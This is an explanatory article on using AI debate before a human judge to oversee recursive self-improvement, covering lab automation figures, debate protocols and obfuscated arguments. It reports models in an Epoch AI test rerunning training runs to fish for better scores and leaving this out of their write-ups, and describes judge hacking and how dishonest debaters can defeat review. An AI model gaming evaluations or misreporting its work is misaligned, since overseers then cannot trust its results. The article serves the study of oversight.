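# AI debate under a human judge as a safeguard for recursive self-improvement

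## What is recursive self-improvement, and what would a debate oversee?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems design and build more capable successors, which then do the same. Each step from a model to the successor it helped build is called a generation. The mathematician I. J. Good speculated about such machines in 1965, and the idea stayed theoretical for decades. It now describes, at least in part, how the largest AI companies work. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publish figures on how much of their research is done by AI systems.

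As AI systems take over more AI research, people find it harder to check. One proposed remedy is debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other about a claim or a planned change, and a human judge picks the winner. The questions the judge would rule on depend on how recursive self-improvement works and how much of the work people still do.

Developers disagree about where recursive self-improvement begins. According to the Associated Press' *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), some apply the term whenever AI gives any feedback on model improvement, while others reserve it for AI that does the whole job autonomously. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the stricter definition and says the company has not reached that point. Under the looser definition, recursive self-improvement began years ago. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated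 Press that developers have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. For oversight, it is best to treat the process as a matter of degree, because people can lose the ability to check the work long before they stop taking part in it.

### The steps of the loop

Each generation goes through the same four steps many times. First, a person or an AI system proposes a change, such as a new training method, a different mix of data or faster code. The second step is implementation, which means writing the code and starting the training run. The developer then evaluates the changed model by comparing it with the old one on tests of ability and safety. Finally, the developer promotes the change, making it part of the recipe for the successor, which can then propose the next change.

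*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes a system, the AI Scientist, that carries out the first three steps on a small scale. It generates research ideas, writes the code, runs the experiments, analyses the data, writes a paper and reviews it. One of its manuscripts passed the first round of peer review at a workshop of a major machine learning conference, though the bar was modest because the workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions. The AI Scientist does not reach the promotion step, because it produces a paper and does not change any model. But it shows how easily the proposer and the evaluator can become the same system.

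A project at Anthropic in April 2026 came closer to recursive self-improvement. The company gave a group of Claude agents (models that act on their own over many steps) an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of roughly $18,000 in computing, though Anthropic reports that the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size production models. The agents designed every experiment and handled the implementation, while people chose the problem, wrote the scoring rubric and kept the decision about what to do with the result.

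### How far companies have automated the loop

Four sets of figures from autumn 2026 give a rough picture, but they measure different things and aren't points on one scale.

Anthropic estimated in September that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised. The estimate is one of a set of indicators proposed in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The Chinese technology site IT之家 described the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then studied how staff and models carried out each kind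 of task, and a separate Claude model graded it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. No category reached full autonomy, but more than 90% of the work reached at least the level of collaboration between people and AI. An obvious weakness of the method is that a Claude model graded Claude's own involvement. The index also measures only who does the work, not whether the work is correct.

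OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, instead counts the tasks that coding agents completed in the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Results varied widely by type of task, with agents succeeding on 79% of checks on training runs but failing 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a model after its training. Running a research programme also takes much more than completing tasks of a few hours, because somebody has to decide which tasks are worth doing.

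METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated whether using AI in research is making models improve faster. Its researchers spent about 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing staff. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speedup to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in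 October 2026* (2026). The speedup came mainly from AI helping researchers. According to Globaia's summary of the findings, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people.

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in research labour, as Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material.) Capability grows through more training compute and through methods that get more out of the same compute. If both sources grow equally fast at first and only the methods then speed up, the methods must improve three times as fast for total growth to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three. Better methods in turn need both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model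 that gives the two equal weight, the output of new methods rises with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra guesses that the present increase in labour is about tenfold, because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, but that number is very uncertain. Even a fivefold increase would produce much more work to check.

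*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises a test in which the research group Epoch AI took people out of the process, with much weaker results. Epoch AI gave two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of GPU time each and no internet access. Each had to invent a technique for post-training, the stage that refines a model after its basic training. The researchers compared these techniques with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, and 15% once the researchers allowed for how much it slowed training. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher, apparently because it had memorised the paper describing the human technique, but still did not fully solve the task.

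Epoch AI's test used one task and one measure, and stronger models have come out since. Still, its result fits with the METR finding better than it first appears to, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks at a company with many people to specify them, while Epoch AI also asked the models to come up with the idea. In late 2026, AI does much of the implementation and a growing part of the evaluation, but people still make most of the choices about what to try and what to promote.

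### Why ordinary review falls behind

If people still decide what to promote, carefully reviewing each change is enough only as long as they can understand the change, have time to read it, and can trust the tests.

Review worked in the test by Epoch AI, but it took considerable effort and expertise. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Owen and Bye regard this as probable reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task well. The researchers caught it because they checked every result by hand. They were specialists with access to the transcripts and a published human method for comparison. A reviewer of a truly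 new method has no such comparison and may not understand why the method works. One Anthropic employee, quoted in the company's essay, already describes days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why".

Volume is the more immediate problem. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, and Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude produces it. IT之家 reports that the automated monitors on Anthropic's agents flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and that about 50 of these, the ones with the highest priority, go to a person. That is one in 2,000 flagged transcripts. The monitors look for dangerous actions, which are easier to identify than unsound research.

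At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads each proposed code change before it is merged. In a retrospective analysis, the company found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, which its engineers had missed. This helps, and any workable scheme will probably include something like it. But a Claude reviewer may share the blind spots of the Claude model whose work it reviews, as well as any undesirable tendencies that model picked up in training.

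Such failures are worse here than in most software because a model can pass them on to its successor. Suppose a model tends to overstate its results slightly, and it helps evaluate a change to the training method. The change looks better than it is, the developer adopts it, and the successor is trained by a process that rewarded overstatement. That successor then evaluates the next change, and people who want to examine it may have to rely on tests that its predecessor wrote. The Decoder quotes Anthropic's warning that under full recursive self-improvement, rare cases of misalignment (a model pursuing something its developers did not intend) could compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". Each step in this prediction is plausible, but nobody has yet achieved full recursive self-improvement or observed misalignment compounding across generations of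 models.

### Debate as a form of scalable oversight

The same difficulty affects how developers train models. In training on human ratings, people compare a model's answers and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict those marks, and the developer then trains the first model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. When people can't tell a good answer from a bad one, this training rewards whatever looks good to them, so a persuasive mistake scores as well as a correct answer.

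Debate is a method of scalable oversight, which means letting a weaker supervisor give correct feedback to a stronger AI system. The developer assigns two AI systems, the debaters, opposite sides of a question, such as whether a new training method really improves the model or only its test score. Each debater earns a reward when the judge rules for its side, so each has an incentive to find faults in the other's case and explain them in terms the judge can follow. The judge is a person, or a weaker AI model standing in for one, and decides the winner under rules that limit how the exchange proceeds. A human judge is a "human above the loop", who takes no part in the work or the exchange but rules on the outcome and can stop it. The hope is that judging an argument between experts takes less knowledge than producing the answer. In the Epoch AI test, an opposing debater with access to the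 transcripts would have had a strong incentive to point out the reruns, and the judge would only have had to look at the relevant lines.

Researchers also use the word "debate" for a different method, in which several AI models try to reach a better answer by comparing their answers, criticising each other and revising until they agree or take a vote. No judge decides the outcome, and no model gains by exposing another's error. If all the models share a mistake, they can agree on it. This kind of discussion may well make models more accurate, but it gives a human supervisor no new way to find out whether they are right.

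One use of debate with a judge is to train models, with the judge's rulings as the reward. The developer runs many debates and uses each ruling to adjust the debaters so that they argue more in the way that won. This shapes the models that will later propose and implement changes. Training needs far more rulings than people can supply, so in practice a weaker AI model has to make most of them. A consistent error by the judge is dangerous because training will teach the debaters to exploit it.

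Debate can be used to review a decision before it is made, without changing the debaters. This review belongs between evaluation and promotion, when the developer decides whether a particular change should go into the successor. Only a few such decisions may come up in a week, so a human judge could take hours over each, with help from specialists. The danger is that a single wrong ruling can put a fault into the next generation. A developer could also train its debaters by debate before relying on them for review. The review would then depend on what they had learned in training, including any skill at winning with a bad case.

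## How can a weaker judge rule on an argument between stronger systems?

The judge has to pick the right winner while knowing less than either debater, whether a developer uses debate to train models or to review a change. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) described a game meant to make this possible.

The three researchers, then at OpenAI, took the board game Go as their model. A beginner can't tell whether a champion's move is good. But if two champions finish the game from there, the beginner can count the score and see who won.

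### The rules of the game

In a debate, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, using an instruction such as "choose the debater who 'said the most useful true thing'". The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss.

Some questions involve more material than the judge can read, such as an entire codebase. The debaters can then reveal small parts of it as they argue. What they reveal has to be genuine. Irving and colleagues point out that debating how a coin landed is useless if nobody ever sees the coin.

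In this original version, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood. A debater can also answer that the question is too hard to settle, and it should win if it can defend that position. In their experiments, however, Irving and colleagues assigned one player the truth and the other a lie. If the honest player beats even the best liar, a model trained to play well should become honest.

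The model trains by self-play, which means it learns by playing against copies of itself. This keeps the two sides equally strong, and each improvement gives the model a harder opponent. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at Go this way. After training, the developer can ask the model a question and just take its opening answer, because the training rewarded answers that hold up in a debate.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with two debaters, Alice and Bob, who argue over where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Each reply might change which debater the judge would pick, so the debate should run until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

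The exchange leaves out most of the factors relevant to the choice, such as the beaches or the weather in February. It follows a single line of argument, and a debater that abandons its line loses. If Alice switched from Alaska to Hawaii, Bob should win, because his answer, Bali, had been enough to beat Alaska.

### Why lying should be harder

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In everyday argument the opposite often seems true, since correcting a one-sentence falsehood can take a page. The rules of AI debate are meant to reduce the liar's advantage. In human debating competitions, speakers lose credit for leaving points unanswered, which rewards opponents for making many weak ones. In AI debate, a debater needs to refute only one of the opponent's points, so a liar who makes ten points needs all ten to survive. This works only if judges apply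 the rule, and Irving and colleagues suspected that people might find it unnatural. After seeing one of a debater's points exposed as misleading, a judge may still believe another that was emotionally convincing.

A lie also has to fit facts that the liar did not choose. Staff at OpenAI tested this with an informal game in which two players saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge did not. The players could say anything they liked, but each could reveal only one pixel, which was always genuine. In a typical exchange, the honest player says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. The liar has to explain the green and says it is a blade of grass in front of a dog. The honest player answers that grass would also show at the top or bottom of the rectangle. The liar has to keep inventing explanations until the dispute comes down to one pixel, which the honest player reveals.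 OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a short web account of the proposal, reports that the honest player tended to win. The players usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to give the liar a fair chance. These were games among colleagues, without published win rates, so they make the claim plausible but don't establish it.

Whether lying is harder has to be tested for each kind of question. If it is harder, Irving and colleagues expect both debaters to tell the truth at equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing only its own strategy. A debater that lied would lose to one that exposed the lie, so the two would compete to argue for the truth as convincingly as possible.

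### What a second player adds

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues model the human judge as a computer program that never makes mistakes but has limited time. The program must finish in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or cube. The yes-or-no problems that such a program can solve alone form the class P.

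NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a proof that a program can check in polynomial time. One example is whether a map can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. Finding such a colouring for a large map may take a very long time, but checking one only requires looking at each border. A single powerful AI can therefore help a weak judge by supplying the colouring. When the answer is "no", there is no colouring to show, and nobody knows of a type of short proof that would work for every such map.

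PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Because the computer can reuse its memory, it can check an enormous number of possibilities one at a time. One problem in this class is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves. A list of winning moves doesn't prove that the first player can force a win, because the opponent might have replied differently, and a proof that covered every reply would be far too long to read.

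With a second player, the judge no longer needs to see every reply. Let *q* be the question and *H* the judge's program, which gives 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". With one adviser, the judge can settle whether there is a statement *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1. Adding an opponent lets the judge settle whether there is an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1 for every reply *y*. The judge could never try every *y*, but an opponent that wants to win will search for one that changes the verdict to "no", and if a perfect opponent can't find one, none exists. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every", which lets the judge settle harder questions.

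| Statements in the debate | What the judge can settle | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | Is *H*(*q*) = 1? | P |
| One | Is there an *x* with *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1? | NP |
| Two | Is there an *x* such that, for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1? | Σ₂P, one level above NP |
| Polynomially many | Is there an *x*₀ such that, for every *x*₁, there is an *x*₂ … with *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1? | PSPACE |

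Irving and colleagues proved a theorem that covers the last row. For any problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge can reach the right answer from a polynomial-length debate if both debaters play perfectly.

Their example of counting prime numbers shows how a debate can settle a question the judge has no time to work through. In a small version, Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are actually six. She must say how many lie in each half of the range, and answers four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The judge checks that four and three make seven. Bob says the count for the upper half is wrong, so Alice splits it into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob challenges the count for 12 to 15, and Alice claims one prime in each half. Bob then picks the pair 14 and 15, and Alice has to say that 15 is the prime. The judge sees that 15 is three times five,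 and Bob wins.

Alice could have put the false prime elsewhere, but a wrong total requires an error on at least one number. Four splits were enough for 16 numbers, and a hundred would be enough for all numbers below 2¹⁰⁰, a list with more than 10³⁰ entries.

Most experts believe that PSPACE is larger than NP, but nobody has proved it. Even the better-known conjecture that P and NP differ was still open in late November 2026, when AI systems had just proved an algebraic analogue of it. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) put the chance that P and NP differ at 96%. If NP and PSPACE were the same, a single AI could give a short proof of anything that a debate can settle, and in this formal sense the second player would add nothing.

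### A worked example: changing a training recipe

The same splitting can apply to a decision in recursive self-improvement. Suppose Alice proposes a change to the recipe for training the next model. The developer has trained a trial model with the new recipe and run both it and the old model through a very large set of tests. Alice claims that the change raises performance and leaves behaviour otherwise unchanged. Bob earns a reward if the judge rejects the claim. Both can search the test records but not alter them.

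Alice splits the claim into two parts, that performance is higher and that behaviour is unchanged. Bob says the part about behaviour is false. Alice splits that part into behaviour in conversation and behaviour when the model works alone as an agent, and Bob disputes the claim about agent behaviour. They continue like this for 20 levels, until they disagree about one short passage in the records. Alice might now claim that, in a particular test, both models stopped before deleting a file they had no permission to delete. The judge reads that passage to check whether she is right.

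Splitting an argument in two, and then splitting each part again, for 20 levels gives 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, final steps. At one minute per step, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need almost nine years to check them all. In the debate, the judge follows one path through the 20 splits and checks only the final step it leads to. Ten more levels would raise the number of final steps to over a billion but add only ten exchanges to the debate.

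If Alice's claim is false, at least one of its halves is false, and the same holds for each false half below it, so a perfect Bob can always follow false halves down to a false final step. If the claim is true, every final step is true, and Alice wins whichever path Bob takes. The single path is evidence about the other million steps only because an opponent looking for a fault chose it. Checking one step at random would be nearly worthless, because if exactly one step were false, the check would find it about once in a million tries.

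Alice could also cheat in the splitting, for instance by leaving out how the model behaves in languages other than English. Bob can then challenge the split, and the judge decides whether the two halves cover the whole. The splits for the performance part are simple sums, as with the primes. If Alice claims that the trial model solved 700 more tasks than the old one, Alice might say that 400 were in the first half of the test set and 300 in the second. The splitting continues in this way until a claim covers a single task.

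In cross-examination, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Debate is efficient with your time*, the judge doesn't follow the path at all. Alice writes out every step at once, Bob points to one of them, and the judge checks only that one. For a calculation made of 1,048,576 elementary logical operations, the judge has to read only 23 bits: 20 to locate the disputed operation, one for the result Alice claimed for it, and two for its inputs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that every problem in PSPACE has a debate in which the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

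This moves the work to the debaters, since Alice has to write the entire argument and Bob has to search it. Bits are also a poor measure of human effort, because checking one logical operation takes no understanding, while deciding whether two models behaved the same way in a test may take a lot. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether debates between real language models would save as much reading.

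### The digit experiment of 2018

In 2018 language models were too weak to argue usefully, so Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier, trained to recognise a digit from six of its inked pixels chosen at random. On its own it was right 59.4% of the time. In the debate, two players saw the whole image, and one argued for the correct digit while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing inked pixels, three each, and the judge decided which of the two digits fitted the six pixels better. The honest player won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels instead of six, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.

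Much of the gain came from making the liar name a digit in advance. Irving and colleagues also ran the game without this rule, so the judge chose among all ten digits and any wrong choice counted as a win for the liar. The honest player's success fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. These figures are a fairer comparison with the judge's solo accuracy, which also came from a choice among ten digits. Even with the rule, the honest player faced a harder test than a single choice between two digits, because the researchers let the liar try all nine wrong digits for each image and gave the liar the win if any of them worked.

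So a fixed, weak judge can do much better when two informed opponents choose what it sees. But we can learn little about people from this experiment, because the judge was an image classifier. A classifier has no opinions about the matter in dispute, and no debater can flatter or confuse it with words. The players also couldn't make false statements, because every pixel they revealed was real. They didn't learn to debate, but relied on a search program that simulated 10,000 continuations before each move and had full access to the judge, so it could test moves before playing them. The players knew more than the judge but weren't any cleverer, while the worry is about systems that reason better than the people overseeing them. More recent experiments, such as those in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), use language models, with a critic arguing to a weaker judge about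 a stronger model's answer.

In the digit experiment, the judge's mistakes were scattered over many digits when it saw random pixels, but the successful lies in the debates were concentrated on 8 and 9. Irving and colleagues suspect that this happened because the rules kept the honest player from showing the decisive evidence. Players could reveal only inked pixels, so an honest player could not show a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

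### What the theorem assumes

Irving and colleagues call the link to PSPACE an analogy, and it has a gap. Under the theorem, each problem has some judge for which debate works, and that judge can be designed to suit the problem, but developers have to use human judges. Even with a suitable judge, the result depends on perfect play, a judge who is right about the final step, and a question that the debaters can break down.

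Perfect play means that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the recipe example, Bob must know at each of the 20 levels which half contains the fault. If neither debater can find the fault, a false claim can win. Training brings real models only part of the way to perfect play, and self-play is not guaranteed in general to reach it. Irving and colleagues describe one way self-play could fail. Both debaters become honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any. One of them then starts lying again and wins for a while.

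The judge in the theorem has little time but never errs. Never erring is a demanding requirement because the debaters choose which step the judge will see. A judge who is right about 99% of the final steps in the recipe example would still be wrong about more than 10,000 of them. If Alice's claim is true, a dishonest Bob needs to reach only one true step that the judge would call false. A judge's accuracy on randomly chosen steps is therefore a poor guide to how often the judge will pick the right winner. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of training with an AI judge, describes judge hacking, in which debaters learn to exploit the judge's errors, as the default outcome with current models unless the developer restricts the debaters.

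The last assumption is that the truth of the whole follows from the truth of the parts. This holds for sums, such as the number of tasks solved, but is less clear for behaviour. A model might have become slightly more persuasive and slightly less cautious, and the two changes could be dangerous together even if each is harmless alone. Bob could object that the split ignores the combination, but the judge would then have to rule on a broad question instead of a small one. Arguments that add up many pieces of weak evidence pose a similar problem, because an opponent can attack any one piece as inconclusive. Irving and colleagues suggest making debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. They add that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

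Training a model involves a lot of randomness, which causes a further problem. If each step of a process includes some chance, a dishonest debater can pick outcomes that are each plausible but would almost never occur together, and a judge who checks any single step will find nothing wrong. In theory, the developer can prevent this by fixing all the random numbers in advance as part of the question, but Irving and colleagues doubt that real debaters could learn to argue about a chaotic process in this way. The reruns in Epoch AI's test were a simple case of this problem. Every training run was genuine, but the choice of which one to report was misleading. To expose that, Bob would need a record of all the runs, including the ones Alice left out.

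## What happens when neither debater can find the flaw?

Even with complete records, Bob can lose to a false claim because he can't find the flaw in it. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often cause this. They had people debate physics problems in front of human judges, and tightened the rules whenever a dishonest debater found a new way to cheat. For instance, they responded to dodged questions by requiring explicit claims and objections.

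One trick still worked after every change. A dishonest debater could make an obfuscated argument, a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could find. Both debaters may suspect or even know that the conclusion is false, but the honest one can't show the judge why.

### One false step in a thousand

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with an argument of 1,000 steps, all of which have to be true for the conclusion to follow. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can only challenge a step at random, so he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the false one. Otherwise, the judge checks a true step and rules for Alice. To have a 95% chance of finding the flaw, the judge would have to check 950 different steps, which is almost as much work as checking the whole argument.

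Giving weight to Bob's general suspicion doesn't help, because a dishonest Bob can also say there is an error somewhere but he can't tell where, even if Alice's 1,000 steps are all true. In both debates the judge sees a long argument, a vague objection and a step that turns out to be correct. If the judge sides with Alice in such cases, liars can win with long arguments, but siding with Bob means rejecting every long argument, including the sound ones.

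Obfuscated arguments are also easy to produce. Barnes and Christiano describe a general method, which is simplest in formal logic. Alice wants to defend a false claim, *F*. She picks another claim, *A*, that seems about 50% likely to be true, and asserts both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". If *A* is true, the second assertion is false, because *F* is false. If *A* is false, the first assertion is false and the second is true, because logicians treat an "if" statement with a false condition as true. So exactly one of the two is false, and Bob can't tell which unless he knows whether *A* is true. Alice can split each assertion again in a similar way. After ten rounds she has 1,024 equally suspect assertions, one of which is false, and she doesn't have to know which one.

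A well-known example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test proves that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors, which are far harder to find. If Alice claims that the number is prime, she can say that it has no prime factor below some value *X* and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but he can't say which without knowing something about the factors. Barnes and Christiano did not think this particular trick would defeat a debate, because Bob could explain to the judge that testing for primes is easy and factoring is hard, and the judge would then give little weight to his failure to name the false statement.

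The physics arguments, about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, had no such giveaway, and the false ones looked much like the true ones. In one honest argument, the debaters had written about 30 statements with less than half of the argument worked out, and their widest disagreement on any final statement was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side. Barnes and Christiano published examples but no success rates, so their report shows that skilled people can make false physics arguments that are hard to tell from true ones, but not how often AI debaters would do so in other subjects.

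Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust only two kinds of argument: those short enough for a random search to find a flaw, and those robust enough to be wrong only if they contain many flaws. In complexity theory terms, this greatly reduces what debate can settle. Debaters with unlimited computing power can settle any question in PSPACE. If they can only do polynomial-time work, Barnes and Christiano put the limit at a class called MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that may use random numbers. The second debater would then still save the judge a lot of reading, but would add few questions to those the judge can settle.

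### Why AI research invites such arguments

Many claims about a successor model rest on long chains of experiments. Suppose Alice claims that a new training recipe makes the successor no more likely than the current model to conceal its mistakes, and cites 300 experiments as evidence. Each experiment supports her claim only if the logs are complete, the scoring program can detect concealment, neither model detected that it was being tested, and both models ran under the same settings. With four conditions per experiment, Bob has at least 1,200 to consider. He may have good reason to doubt the conclusion, such as similar recipes having caused concealment before, and still not know which condition failed. He may also need computing time to find out, because checking some conditions could mean repeating a training run.

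Research also involves many choices that someone could defend either way. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent doing a quantitative social science project. The agent has to obey rules that its instructions may never mention, such as not calculating hundreds of subgroup statistics and then building the paper around the most surprising one. Each choice can look reasonable on its own, so an agent that is too optimistic about its results could produce an obfuscated argument without intending to deceive anyone.

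Honest debaters may also be unable to explain their correct judgments. An experienced researcher can be justifiably 90% confident that a method will fail, after seeing many similar ones, and still be unable to write an argument that an outsider could check step by step. The same may be true of an AI system that has learned from a huge amount of data. In a debate, it has to replace its real reasons with an explicit argument, which may be much longer, and it may be no better at finding errors in that argument than in another debater's.

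### Writing out every step

In the first repair, Alice writes down the whole argument in steps small enough for a person to check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) uses cross-examination, where the judge checks only the step that Bob points to, and adds a limit on the honest debater's work. If solving the problem takes *T* steps, the honest debater can win with work that grows only slightly faster than *T*, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with *T*.

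This stops obfuscation because Bob can check every step. Each step is a question that a person could answer, and the theory assumes that the debaters can accurately predict what a person would say. Bob goes through all 1,000 steps, finds the false one and points to it.

People often disagree, so a second version of the protocol treats human judgment as a probability. Suppose Alice reviews the literature on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because of its methods. She has to state how likely a person is to call the study flawed, say 75%. If Bob objects, a group of human raters judges the study, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 75%.

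However, small errors in such estimates must not add up, so the theorem requires that an error in the individual judgments changes the probability of the final answer by at most *K* times as much, where *K* is a fixed number. The average of many people's answers meets this condition, but whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even does not, because one mistake reverses it. The number of human judgments grows with the square of *K*, and it can be large even when it is constant. With *K* = 1, the formula in the paper gives roughly 20 million ratings of the disputed step. The theorem describes how the number of judgments grows, but it doesn't give a practical estimate of how many are needed.

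The main limitation is that somebody has to write the complete argument. For a large change to a company's code, Alice would have to document how and why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an essay on the same protocol, considers an AI system that solves a problem in steps that people can't judge. If there are 1,000 such steps and each takes another 1,000 to explain to a person, the full argument has a million steps. It would be far less work for Alice to write the 1,000 short steps and explain only the one that Bob disputes, which makes about 2,000 in all. But Bob would then have to know which step to dispute, and he may not be able to find the flawed one.

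The essay also explores a way to catch Alice bluffing. Bob makes up a similar problem to which he secretly knows the answer, and puts it to a fresh copy of Alice. With prime numbers, he can multiply two primes of his own and ask whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If the copy claims to know the answer and gets it wrong, Bob can prove the error. This method fails for some cryptography problems because nobody can efficiently make up a realistic example together with its answer. It is still unclear which research questions Bob could do this for.

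### Putting odds on each claim

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the short argument but changes Bob's job. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one, says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and splits that sub-claim further. At the last level, a human judge decides. In each round, Alice earns a reward proportional to Bob's error if she named its direction correctly. Before the judge is involved, the protocol measures this error by comparing Bob's estimates for the parts with his earlier estimate for the whole.

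Suppose, for simplicity, that Alice presents all 1,000 steps of the false argument at once. Bob says that the conclusion is false, that exactly one step is false, and that each step is 99.9% likely to be true. These estimates are consistent. Alice doesn't know where the error is either, so whichever step she picks is almost certainly true. Bob's estimate for that step is then off by only 0.1 percentage points, so she earns almost nothing by challenging it. Bob wins without finding the flaw, because Alice now has to show that his doubts are misplaced.

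The same tactic works against some true arguments. If all 1,000 steps are true and Bob gives the same estimates, he is completely wrong about the conclusion but off by only a tenth of a point on each step. Alice, though honest, also earns almost nothing.

To exclude such cases, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong whenever each sub-claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. In the example, a 0.1% chance of error in each step was enough to make the conclusion certainly false, so ρ is 1,000. Suppose instead that the claim is about what most studies on a drug show, and Alice counts 66 out of 99 in favour. 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 66 divided by 17, or about 4.

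| What the conclusion needs | What would overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of 99 studies, and Alice counts 66 | 17 errors among the 66 | About 4 |
| A majority of 99 studies, and Alice counts 50 | 1 error among the 50 | 50 |
| All of 99 steps | 1 error among the 99 | 99 |

An honest Alice can earn a reward if she finds one stable way to split the claim and knows the right answer to every sub-claim. If every split she can find is unstable, she may lose even though she is right. False claims still fail on average, whether or not the argument is stable, so the protocol errs on the side of rejection, and a developer using it to review changes to a training recipe would turn down some good ones. The need for a stable split also gives Alice a reason to collect overlapping evidence. In a dispute over code, she could supply so many tests that the code would probably be sound even if Bob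 doubted each test a little.

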